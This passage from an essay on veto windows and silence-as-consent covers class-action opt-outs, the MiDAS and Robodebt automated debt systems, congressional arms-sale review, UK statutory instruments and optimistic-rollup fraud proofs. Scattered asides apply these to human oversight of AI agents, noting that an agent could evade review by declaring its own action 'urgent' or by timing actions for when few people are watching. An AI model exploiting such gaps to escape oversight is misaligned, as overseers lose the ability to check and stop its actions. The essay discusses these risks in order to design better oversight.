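In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, such as all the customers a bank has overcharged. Where members have a right to opt out, they get a notice and a deadline. Anyone who opts out keeps the right to sue separately, and the result binds everyone else. Any settlement needs the judge's approval, and members who stay in the class can object to its terms in court.

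*The Role of Opt-Outs and Objectors in Class Action Litigation* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2004) found that, on average, fewer than 1% of class members opted out and about 1% objected to the settlement.

More recent figures on investor lawsuits count settlements instead of people. In Cornerstone Research's *Opt-Out Cases in Securities Class Action Settlements*, about 3.4% of settlements before 2014 had opt-outs, compared with 8.9% from 2014 to 2018. A later update, *Opt-Outs in Securities Class Action Settlements*, counts 115 class actions with at least one opt-out between 1996 and June 2022. A settlement counts even if a single pension fund leaves and thousands of other investors stay, so these percentages don't show what share of investors opt out.

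Dissatisfied members often have no better option than silence, so a judge could be wrong to take such low rates as a sign of satisfaction. Suppose a settlement pays each of 100,000 customers $20, and one of them thinks it should have been $30. If they opt out, they give up $20 for the right to bring a lawsuit that would cost thousands. If they object and win, they add $1 million to the settlement but receive only $10 of it, far less than a lawyer would charge. Leslie (2007), in *The Significance of Silence*, treats this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from an objection but nobody gains enough to make one. So nearly everyone would stay silent about this settlement whether or not it was fair.

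The investor cases offer some support for this explanation. In CCBJ's interview *Opt-Out Cases in Securities Class Action Settlements*, a researcher named Harris said that settlements of at least $500 million led to an opt-out case more than half the time, but that in smaller cases a separate lawsuit isn't worth the money. Dissatisfaction alone would explain this pattern only if investors were unhappiest with the biggest settlements, which seems unlikely. Part of the pattern may arise because bigger settlements probably include more investors who are large enough to sue alone. If each had an independent 1% chance of opting out, at least one would do so in about 10% of settlements with ten such investors and about 50% of settlements with seventy.

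None of this shows how many members read their notice, because members who threw it away unopened end up in the class along with those who read it, weighed the money involved and didn't bother to opt out.

Class members may also opt out for reasons other than money. Williams (2015) points to those who don't want anyone to assert their claim at all. For example, an employee might not want to sue a firm they like, even if a win would bring them $20. The right to opt out matters to that employee although the claim is too small to sue over, and a low opt-out rate doesn't justify removing it.

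Almendares (2023) argues in *The Undemocratic Class Action* that judges should stop trying to make class actions more democratic and instead examine the lawyers' fees and the structure of the settlement, to ensure that the lawyers do well only if the class does. That seems right for small claims, where a judge can learn almost nothing from a lack of objections. Objections can still be informative, however. If 5% of customers took the trouble to opt out of a $20 settlement, the judge would have good reason to ask what was wrong with it.

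### Asking the people who said nothing

The follow-up that Ellickson and Hawes did with parents can work for almost any veto window. The organisation running the window picks a random sample of the people who stayed silent, contacts them some other way, and asks whether they saw the notice and what they wanted. Anyone who was against the action can also explain why they didn't object.

Suppose 1,000 people receive a notice, 50 refuse and 950 say nothing, a silence rate of 95%. At least three different situations could produce those numbers:

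| | Silence is agreement | Most people never saw the notice | Refusing is too much trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read the notice | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who object, or would if they knew | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| People who refuse | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Silent people who agree, or would if they knew | 950 | 500 | 500 |
| Silent people who object, or would if they knew | 0 | 450 | 450 |

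In the middle column, half of the 100 people who read the notice object, and all of those objectors refuse. Half of the 900 people who never saw the notice would have done the same if they had read it. In the last column, everyone reads the notice and half object, but only one in ten objectors refuses.

Phoning a random hundred of the people who stayed silent would be enough to tell whether they agree, aren't getting the notice, or find it too much trouble to refuse. If they agree, none of the hundred will object. In either of the other cases, about 47 will. Asking whether they read the notice separates those two cases, because about 95 will say no if the notice isn't reaching people, and none will if the problem is the trouble of refusing. If nobody in the hundred objects, the true share of objectors among the silent is probably below 3%, though that could still be 28 people.

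Some of the calls can go unanswered too. If only 60 of the 100 people answer and all 60 agree, the share of objectors in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 40%, and people who ignore a phone call may well be the ones who ignored the notice. Ellickson and Hawes found that chasing them is expensive, but chasing 40 people costs much less than chasing 950.

The Kentucky parents overstated how often they returned the form, which is a reason to ask people "What was the notice about?" instead of "Did you read it?", and to ask within days. Calling before the window closes is better still, because anyone who objects can still stop the action.

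## Automated debt notices that became final without a reply

In two government systems, people who ignored a letter, or never received it, ended up owing money. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to rule that people had committed benefit fraud. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged incomes to claim back welfare payments. In both, the government proposed the debt, and the person who would have to pay it was the reviewer.

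### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

Suppose a warehouse worker in Michigan earns $1,000 a week for the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job, and claims unemployment benefits for the other nine. The employer reports $4,000 for the quarter without listing the weeks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS spread a quarter's pay evenly over all 13 weeks, so the worker would seem to have earned about $308 in each of the nine weeks for which they had truthfully reported no wages.

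MiDAS flagged mismatches like this one and sent the person a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. People who had chosen paperless contact had 10 days to reply, and people who used the post had 14. If they didn't reply in time, the default was a finding that they had knowingly deceived the agency.

Replying could also lead to a fraud finding. The second question came with a list of answers, and MiDAS found fraud whenever someone chose "I needed the money", or answered that somebody else had filed the claim or reported for them. It did so even if they also answered that they hadn't lied on purpose. Fraud legally required intent, which the software could not judge.

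The agency then sent notices of its finding, which opened a second window of 30 days to protest before the finding became final. For overpayments of $500 or more, people had to repay the money plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, faced a claim for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. If someone didn't pay, MiDAS arranged to intercept their tax refunds, and if those weren't enough, the agency took part of their wages.

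### Software alone and software with staff

The state later rechecked the fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the cases that the computer resolved from those that it passed to an investigator:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
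|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the program started the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93%, from the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier, partial review. That review reversed 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% is a better estimate for findings made by software alone, because it covers far more of them.

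A reversal didn't always mean the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In other cases, people hadn't earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed benefits for. So MiDAS may have been reasonably good at spotting overpayments, but it was terrible at identifying fraud, which the large penalties depended on. Examiners overturned every fraud finding that was based on a missing reply, perhaps partly because of a decision that silence could never prove intent, rather than evidence that each person was honest.

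Staff involvement did not guarantee a real check. Staff could use the same decision trees as the software, and in postal cases they could simply click to record that no reply had arrived. In an interim review of cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the cases it reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Investigators may also have received different kinds of cases from those the computer resolved, so their judgement may not explain the whole gap between 85% and 44%.

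The number of automated cases depends on the definition. In an earlier lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of findings might have come from what the plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". In its final review, it counted 64% of the unappealed cases as resolved by computer.

### Robodebt's averages

Robodebt made a similar mistake with longer periods. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the second half. Robodebt would average that income over the year's 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 a fortnight. The student would then seem to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, even though every report they made was true.

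The debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Officials could have found the flaw before sending the first letter, because it was in the arithmetic.

Before the scheme, staff had investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, lists a "manual intervention" phase followed by an "online compliance intervention". The online version moved much of the work to recipients. Letters told people to check the tax office's figures and submit payslips and bank statements, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. If someone didn't reply, the system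 could raise a debt from their averaged income without an officer investigating first.

The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme affected 433,000 people and that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. That is about A$2,000 each on average.

### Why objecting failed

Many of the people MiDAS accused had little reason to look out for a notice, because it checked claims from the previous six years and sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. The agency didn't check whether their addresses were current, and when letters came back as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending more to the same place. Paperless users got a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud.

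The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Teddy Broe missed the agency's notices because they went to an online account he had stopped using. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, phoned the agency in December 2014 and gave it the address of a homeless shelter. The agency didn't resend the questionnaire she had missed, and issued a fraud finding 17 days later.

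Some people had access to their notices and still didn't act on them, like the subscribers who paid for months they didn't want. Someone logged in to Cahoo's account 22 times between her questionnaire and the fraud finding a year later. Cahoo admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails and neglected to read its letters.

People who did read their notices could struggle to tell what they had to answer. MiDAS sent separate notices about the overpayment and about fraud. They had the same title but often different case numbers, and neither mentioned the other. The fraud notice didn't explain why the agency thought the person had acted on purpose. In Australia, Robodebt letters gave no reason for the debt and, for some periods, no phone number. A Senate inquiry quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog, heard that staff couldn't explain the debts to people who got in touch.

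The hardest problem was that the burden of proof fell on the person who received the notice. Someone who received a Robodebt letter in 2016 might need payslips from a casual job they had held six years before. The Royal Commission heard evidence that the welfare office refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. In Michigan, a worker could face a fraud finding because their employer hadn't listed their pay by week. The US drug regulator instead puts the burden on the party that wants to act, so an applicant has to wait if its trial application lacks the data to judge the trial's safety. An AI agent would repeat the mistake if it announced that it would close an account unless the owner proved they still needed it.

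Objecting on time didn't always stop the seizure. Grant Bauserman filed a timely protest in December 2014 against a claim for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September it declared its findings void, and it later returned the money.

### Few appeals, many errors

Of roughly 67,700 fraud cases, 4,955, or about 7%, were resolved through appeals. The state later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. A manager who took silence as agreement would have wrongly concluded that at least 93% of the findings were right.

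People who disagree with a debt notice may stay silent for any of the reasons that parents and class members did, or they may pay anyway. One person told the Australian Senate inquiry that they had paid the full amount just to be done with it. In the records, that debt would look much like one the person had accepted.

The results of appeals were a better guide to the accuracy of the notices than the number of appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of misrepresentation cases and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest. This was an excellent reason to check some of the findings that nobody had appealed. It didn't show that 92% of all findings were wrong, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than average. The backlog of appeals, which had passed 26,000 cases by April 2015,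 was also a warning.

The public learned the error rate only after the agency had stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases. That audit came out six months after the change and 28 months after MiDAS began operating. The 93% figure followed in December 2016 and the full review in August 2017.

People inside the agency had doubts much earlier. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* recounts testimony from agency lawyer Stephen Geskey that he had unsuccessfully advised against the decision trees for fraud. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from April 2014, turned off the automated findings after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Yet she testified that she hadn't known of any "issues" beyond an occasional hiccup.

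Rechecking a small random sample of the computer's findings in the first month would probably have exposed the problem.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from APRA, the country's financial regulator. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In the meantime, ministers defended it. The Goulburn Post quotes the royal commission's finding that one of them, Stuart Robert, cited statistics on the accuracy of debts "which he knew could not be right". Robert replied that he was the minister who had worked to get legal advice and close the scheme down.

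### Efficiency and fraud control

Michigan wanted MiDAS to make the agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). CSG, a contractor on the project, also wanted automation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the result too punitive. That reluctance now looks like a safeguard, because so many of the computer's findings turned out to be wrong.

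In September 2015 an official at the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not make fraud findings. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. The department disagreed, and in November it reported that Michigan had broken federal law, partly by finding intent without having staff assess it. The state's auditor gave its most serious rating to the agency's failure to gather supporting information and explain its accusations.

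The agency's goals could justify a fraud finding by default only if most findings were right or a false one did little harm. Counting every reversal as a false finding gives a false-finding rate of 85%. At that rate, the formula from the shared-drive example favours the default only if a false finding does less than about 18% of the harm of missing a real fraud. That is hard to believe when a false finding can cost someone five times what they were overpaid.

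Australia's government launched Robodebt to catch and deter welfare fraud and hoped to save billions, but the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026). The Royal Commission described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*) and as a costly failure in both human and economic terms. The department also had to hire temporary staff to handle the enquiries it generated, and they often lacked the expertise to answer them.

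### Rulings, settlements and more deadlines

American judges disagreed about how much the chance to object had protected people. The federal district court saw strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures failed basic standards of fairness. But it refused to let about 67,000 people sue as a group, because their experiences differed and each case would depend partly on whether the person had received a notice.

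In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. In its opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the court stressed that these four had questionnaires, a 30-day window and several levels of appeal before they lost any money. No earlier case had clearly forbidden such a procedure, and the court didn't decide whether the forms were constitutional. But counting the available appeals is an incomplete measure of protection, because it leaves out how many people could realistically use them.

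Bauserman and Broe did better in the state courts. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations like those the two men alleged. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were expected to receive a share. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) confirms that fewer people were eligible because a 2019 ruling had excluded those who didn't file within six months of first losing money.

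In Australia, a first robodebt settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. New evidence from the Royal Commission then led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved on 23 June 2026, according to its *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The second settlement provides another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. The Department of Social Services expects payments to start before the end of 2026, according to its *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

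The second settlement also had a deadline. Group members had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose the right to claim compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The 125,000 who registered are fewer than a third of the 433,000 people the scheme affected, though some of the others may not have been eligible. Services Australia sent the notices by post, email, text message or online inbox, so anyone whose contact details had changed could miss these notices too.

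## Legislatures that can block a decision but rarely do

Unlike many people who received Robodebt letters, members of a legislature have staff and legal advice to help them respond, and long experience with the notices they receive, but they also rarely block a decision. The US Congress has had a veto window over arms sales since 1974 and has never used it to permanently block a sale. In Britain, the House of Commons last annulled a regulation under a similar rule in 1979.

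### Thirty days to stop an arms sale

The Congressional Research Service's guide *Arms Sales* (2026) describes how Congress can block a large arms sale. The president must formally notify Congress and then wait 30 days before completing the sale, or 15 days if the buyer is a close ally (a NATO member, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel or New Zealand). The sale then goes ahead unless both chambers pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

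Congress could originally block an arms sale by a simple majority in both chambers, without the president's approval. In 1983 the Supreme Court held, in an immigration case, that Congress couldn't overturn executive branch decisions without presenting its resolution to the president, and in 1986 Congress changed the arms-sale rule to match. Since then, to block a sale, Congress has needed either the signature of the president, whose administration proposed it, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

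The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 resolutions against arms sales since 1974. Only one became law, and it merely delayed a sale to Jordan in 1985. The next year Congress passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, Ronald Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 1989 the Senate again fell one vote short of overriding a veto, this time over a plan to develop a fighter jet with Japan.

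Interest in objecting has varied over the decades. Senators introduced 61 of the resolutions on a single day in September 1976. The fact sheet lists none between October 1992 and July 2006, though it notes that it may have missed some. In 2019 the Senate passed resolutions against 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The House passed three of them, Donald Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. These reviewers had read the notices and objected, but their objections did not stop the transfers.

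Congress's own procedures use up much of the window. To force a vote, a senator must introduce a resolution and give the Foreign Relations Committee 10 days to consider it, so in a 30-day window the senator has to introduce it by about day 20. For a commercial sale to a close ally, the committee still gets 10 days but the window is only 15, so the senator has to introduce it by about day 5. For government-to-government sales to the same countries, the committee gets five days. A recess can make this worse, because it can pause the committee's deadline but never the window for the sale. In the House, the law provides no way to force a resolution out of committee.

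After the window closes, Congress can still pass a law against a sale until delivery, but the United States may already have signed a contract and could have to pay for breaking it. On 15 April 2026 the Senate voted on motions to take up resolutions against selling bulldozers and 1,000-pound bombs to Israel. The motions failed by 40 to 59 and 36 to 63, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Wednesday, April 15, 2026* (2026). The bulldozers appear to be the ones in a notice Congress received more than 13 months earlier. Responsible Statecraft's *Senate again fails to block weapons to Israel* describes the votes as the fourth such effort since October 2023 and reports growing support among Democrats, 27 of whom had voted to block sales in July 2025. Forty votes is still far short of the 67 needed to override a veto in a full Senate.

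### Emergencies that skip the window

The president can also skip the wait by declaring that an emergency requires an immediate sale. Trump's secretary of state did this for the 22 transfers in 2019, and the Biden administration did it for sales to Ukraine and Israel. In March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, the second Trump administration issued at least seven emergency notices for sales to Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait. In May it approved nearly $9 billion more for the region without the standard review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approves Nearly $9 Billion in Weapons Sales to Mideast States* (2026).

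Some of these sales may have been urgent. If missiles are about to hit a city, a 15-day delay in supplying air defences could do enormous harm. But whoever proposes the sale decides what counts as an emergency, and Congress can overrule that decision only through the same process that has never blocked a sale. An AI agent would have the same loophole if it could skip the countdown by labelling its own action "urgent".

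### British regulations that stand unless annulled

British ministers make thousands of regulations under powers that Parliament has given them. Most follow the "negative procedure", under which either House usually has 40 days to annul a regulation by a simple vote. Neither House needs to override a veto, so an objection is much easier to enforce than in Congress. But a regulation can take effect before the 40 days are up, and then Parliament can only undo it, as at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

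MPs still rarely vote on negative instruments. In the three parliamentary sessions from 1997 to 2000, ministers put 4,098 before the Commons and MPs held 18 votes on them, or about one for every 228, according to a written answer in Hansard, Parliament's official record. On 22 February 2000, the Lords annulled an instrument that set rules for elections to the new Greater London Authority. Hansard (2002) gives this as the only negative instrument the Lords were known to have rejected outright, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, says they haven't rejected another since.

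An MP who wants to annul a regulation tables a motion known as a prayer, but it is difficult to get the motion debated. *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) explains that the government controls the Commons timetable. The government, which proposed the regulation, therefore largely decides whether MPs get to debate it. Fox and Fowler, of the research charity the Hansard Society, were writing during a week in which MPs debated such motions on three successive days, giving a last-minute boost to the government's record for a session that was about to end.

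According to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*, a prayer from the official opposition is likely to get a debate, but a prayer from an ordinary MP is unlikely to get one unless many others support it. Peers have more chances to get a debate because the government controls less of the time in the Lords. They can also pass a motion of regret, which criticises a regulation but leaves it in force. This lets them object without confronting the elected government, an option MPs don't have.

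Parliament rarely rejects regulations even when they need its approval, as they do under the "affirmative procedure". As of 2002, the Lords' records showed two rejections under that procedure, in 1968 and 2000. Mitchell, in *The dangers of delegated legislation*, cites a count by the former judge Lord Judge that Parliament had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments of all kinds since 1950, or one in 10,000. With a rate that low across both procedures, the default can't be the main reason for the lack of rejections. A better explanation is that the government usually commands a majority in the Commons.

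Compulsory votes may not produce much scrutiny either. *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) compares the lengths of debates and suggests that parliamentarians give more meaningful scrutiny to instruments they choose to debate than to those the rules require them to consider. That would fit approval fatigue, but members probably choose the most controversial instruments, which would be debated for longer under any procedure.

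### Cancelling the last president's rules

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new federal rule with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. A fast-track procedure makes it hard for senators to delay the vote. The signature is the main obstacle, because presidents seldom want to cancel their own administration's rules.

In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress introduced 208 resolutions to overturn 122 rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. None became law, and Joe Biden vetoed 11. But in 2025, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, Donald Trump signed 22, as Ballotpedia (2025) reports. Of the 42 resolutions that had become law by the end of that year, Trump had signed 38 over his two terms, Biden three, and George W. Bush one, in 2001. All three had succeeded a president from the other party.

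Congress successfully used this veto once in the first 20 years it was available and 41 times in the next nine. The increase doesn't mean that Congress has become better at spotting bad rules, because a rule's chance of surviving depends heavily on who wins the next election, which has little to do with how carefully anyone has read the rule.

The Act's lookback period allows late reversals. If an agency issues a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a congressional session, Congress can review it afresh in the next session. An outgoing administration therefore has a reason to issue important rules before the cut-off. The exact date depends on how many more days Congress sits, so a cautious agency has to finish early. The GW Regulatory Studies Center built an online tool that shows which rules published in 2024 would be at risk of reversal under different cut-off dates.

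Every administration wants to finish its work before it leaves, so a burst of rules before the cut-off doesn't prove that agencies are avoiding review. But if agencies do rush to meet the cut-off, the veto could make some rules worse because officials would have less time to check them.

In 2025 Congress also cancelled a decision made well before the lookback period. The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026) lists a land-use plan for an oil reserve in Alaska from April 2022. The review period had never started because the agency had not sent the plan to Congress as a rule. Congress could cancel the plan after its own auditors decided that it counted as a rule.

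Something similar happened to three waivers, one of them from 2023, that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* explains that Biden's officials never submitted the waivers because they didn't consider them rules. Trump's officials did submit them, and Republicans in Congress pressed ahead with resolutions against all three, even though the auditors and the Senate's adviser on procedure had concluded that the Act didn't cover the waivers.

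Starting the clock only when the notice arrives sensibly protects against a proposer who acts in secret. With an AI agent, an action nobody had heard about would stay open to challenge. But people may rely on a decision for years and then lose it in a dispute over whether it required notice.

### Bad news on a Friday afternoon

Proposers can also publish a notice when reviewers are busy or away. David Gergen, an adviser to Reagan, said in 1984 that one of the first rules he learned in Washington was to release unwelcome news at 4 p.m. on a Friday.

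Gersen and O'Connell (2009), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, checked whether federal agencies do this. They used records of rulemaking by 47 departments and agencies from 1983 to 2008, including final rules and withdrawals of proposed rules. If agencies ignored the day of the week, about 20% of their decisions would come out on each working day.

| Type of decision | Share announced on a Friday |
|---|---|
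| All final actions | Just under 22% |
| Significant final actions | 31.9% |
| All withdrawals | 29.9% |
| Significant withdrawals | 30.9% |

The second row supports Gergen's rule less than it seems to. When Gersen and O'Connell controlled for political conditions and the type of agency, significant rules were only about 3 percentage points more likely than others to come out on a Friday or weekend. Friday releases of final rules were also no more common when different parties held Congress and the White House, which is when agencies would have most to hide. The figure for withdrawals is less clear, because the tax service made a very large number of them and its routines may have affected the total.

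The evidence that agencies time decisions for congressional recesses is somewhat better. Rules that affected state governments were more likely to come out during a recess. When control of government was divided, withdrawals were also more likely during a recess, but final rules were less likely. Agencies also issue slightly more decisions in December, when Congress is often away, so some of the recess effect may be an end-of-year rush.

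The House was in recess for 114 days in 2007 (31% of the year) and 170 days in 2008 (46%), so many notices would arrive during a recess by chance. If a fixed veto window keeps running through a recess, some reviewers will be away even when the proposer isn't trying to avoid them.

Gersen and O'Connell argue that agencies can make a rule harder to respond to by timing its release, though they can't really hide it, because they have to publish it and specialists watch for it. An interest group that wants Congress to act will find it harder to build support while members are out of town. Timing matters most when reviewers wait for somebody else to alert them. A reviewer who checks every notice on a regular schedule should find the rule whatever day it comes out.

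The weak Friday effect gives little reassurance about AI agents, though. Final rules generally take effect at least 30 days after publication, and people can challenge them in court, so opponents lose little if they miss a weekend. A ten-minute veto window can open and close within a weekend, so an agent would gain much more by choosing a time when few people are watching.

### The case that an unused veto still works

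A veto can also work without being used. If a president knows that Congress would fight a sale, they may change it or never propose it. The arms-sale process has had a stage designed for this since 1976, in which the government privately tells the House and Senate foreign affairs committees about major sales before the formal notice. The current version, which dates from 2012, gives the committees 20 to 40 days to ask questions and raise concerns.

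During that time the chair or the senior opposition member of either committee can place a "hold" on the sale. The State Department has generally not sent the formal notice while a hold was in place, although it legally could. A hold is a much stronger veto than the official one because one member can stop the sale without winning a vote. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* calls holds one of the few practical tools Congress has.

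Objections have changed some sales. In 1981 Reagan made written commitments about a sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, and the Senate then narrowly failed to block it. In the 1986 missile dispute, he dropped 200 Stinger launchers and 600 reloads from the package when he vetoed the resolution. The resolution had passed the Senate with 73 votes, but only 66 senators voted to override the veto, so the concession may have saved the rest of the sale. In 2016 members of Congress objected to using American aid to pay for Pakistan's F-16 jets. The United States asked Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired when Pakistan didn't accept it in time.

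These cases are good evidence that an objection can matter without a successful veto. But somebody objected in all of them, so they don't show that Congress's silence about other sales was due to deterrence.

The threat also has to be believable. Suppose a sale is worth 100 to a president, and removing the disputed missiles would reduce that to 90. If removing them guarantees the sale, it is worthwhile only when Congress has a more than 10% chance of blocking the full sale. After 50 years without a block, a president could reasonably put that chance far lower. Any deterrence today probably comes from other concerns, such as delay, bad publicity and the need for the same members' votes on other bills.

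Those drawbacks haven't stopped the Trump administration from overriding holds and cutting reviews short recently. In February 2025 it sent forward an $8 billion arms package for Israel despite a hold by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee. The package had been in informal review for more than 20 days, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump administration moves to send $8 billion in arms to Israel* (2025). Later that year the administration overrode Meeks's hold on transfers to the UAE. In early 2026 it gave him one hour's notice that it was cutting short the review of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026).

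In June 2026 the administration bypassed Meeks again over more than $700 million of equipment for Turkey. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, Meeks said that the State Department hadn't claimed an emergency and that the equipment wouldn't arrive for years. Holds had depended on custom, which the administration could abandon without breaking the law.

### Telling deterrence from neglect

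A count of vetoes can't be used to tell deterrence from neglect, because it is zero in both cases. The best evidence would come from comparing what the proposer first planned with what it formally announced. If the veto deters proposers, many plans should change after reviewers ask questions, or should omit from the start things that reviewers rejected before. If reviewers are neglectful, they should ask few questions and the plans should go through unchanged. For arms sales, the records needed for this comparison are mostly confidential.

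Another approach is to look at what happens when the review is removed. The 22 transfers in the 2019 emergency declaration were already pending, and Congress had opposed arming the coalition fighting in Yemen. That so many sales went forward at once suggests the review had been holding back at least some of them. If an emergency declaration released only sales that nobody had questioned, that would suggest Congress had been neglecting its review.

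A change of reviewers can also help show whether a veto deters. Republicans lost their congressional majorities in the November 2026 elections, as Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026) reports. If the administration is sensitive to what Congress might do, it should propose fewer controversial arms sales, or smaller ones, once the new members take their seats in January 2027. If it proposes the same sales as before, the veto probably isn't deterring it. The war with Iran could complicate this test by changing the demand for weapons at the same time.

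Whether a possible veto deters harmful proposals is much easier to test with an AI agent, because a company can give it the same tasks with and without a veto window. If the agent proposes fewer harmful actions when it expects a review, the window has some value even if nobody ever objects. If its proposals don't change, the window prevents only the harmful actions that a reviewer notices and stops.

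## Blockchain systems that accept a claim unless someone challenges it

Some blockchain systems pay reviewers for successful objections, whereas members of Congress earn the same salary whether or not they object to an arms sale. These systems also make proposers put up money that they lose if they cheat. But when proposers behave well, reviewers earn nothing and have little reason to keep checking.

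### How an optimistic rollup works

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. On Ethereum, one of the largest, every computer repeats the same calculations, so transactions are slow and expensive. An optimistic rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts the result to Ethereum, which treats it as correct unless someone challenges it within about a week. In February 2025, the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured more than $30 billion, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

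Suppose Ana has $100 on a rollup and sends $30 to Ben. The correct result leaves Ana with $70, but a dishonest proposer posts a result that gives the proposer all $100. The proposer has to lock up a deposit with this claim. Anyone who repeats the calculation can see that the claim is false and post a rival claim with their own deposit.

To settle the dispute on Arbitrum and Optimism, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, as ARDC's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups* explains. The resulting "fraud proof" is small and takes little computation, so Ethereum can check it without redoing all the work. The winner gets their deposit back and the loser forfeits theirs. If nobody challenges the claim in time, it becomes final and the proposer can withdraw Ana's money.

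One honest challenger is enough to block a false claim, whereas a senator who objects to an arms sale needs a majority in both houses of Congress, and then usually two-thirds to override a veto. But challenging can require a lot of money. Arbitrum requires a deposit of at least 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency), or about $9.8 million, according to *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). At 5% annual interest, tying up that money costs about $56 an hour.

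### A game between a cheater and a checker

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) models a rollup as a game between a proposer, who can cheat or be honest, and a checker, who can check the proposer's claim or not. In a simplified version, a proposer who cheats gains G if nobody checks and loses a deposit S if the checker catches it. The checker pays C to check and earns a reward R if it finds cheating.

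| | The proposer cheats | The proposer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The checker checks | Proposer: −S. Checker: R − C | Proposer: 0. Checker: −C |
| The checker doesn't check | Proposer: G. Checker: 0 | Proposer: 0. Checker: 0 |

If the checker always checked, the proposer would never cheat. The checker would then be paying C for nothing and would stop, which would make cheating profitable again. So as long as R is larger than C, neither side can settle on one choice. The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, where each side chooses at random, with probabilities such that the other can't gain by changing.

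Let q be the probability that the checker checks. Cheating then earns the proposer (1 − q)G − qS on average, and honesty earns 0. The two are equal when

q = G/(G + S).

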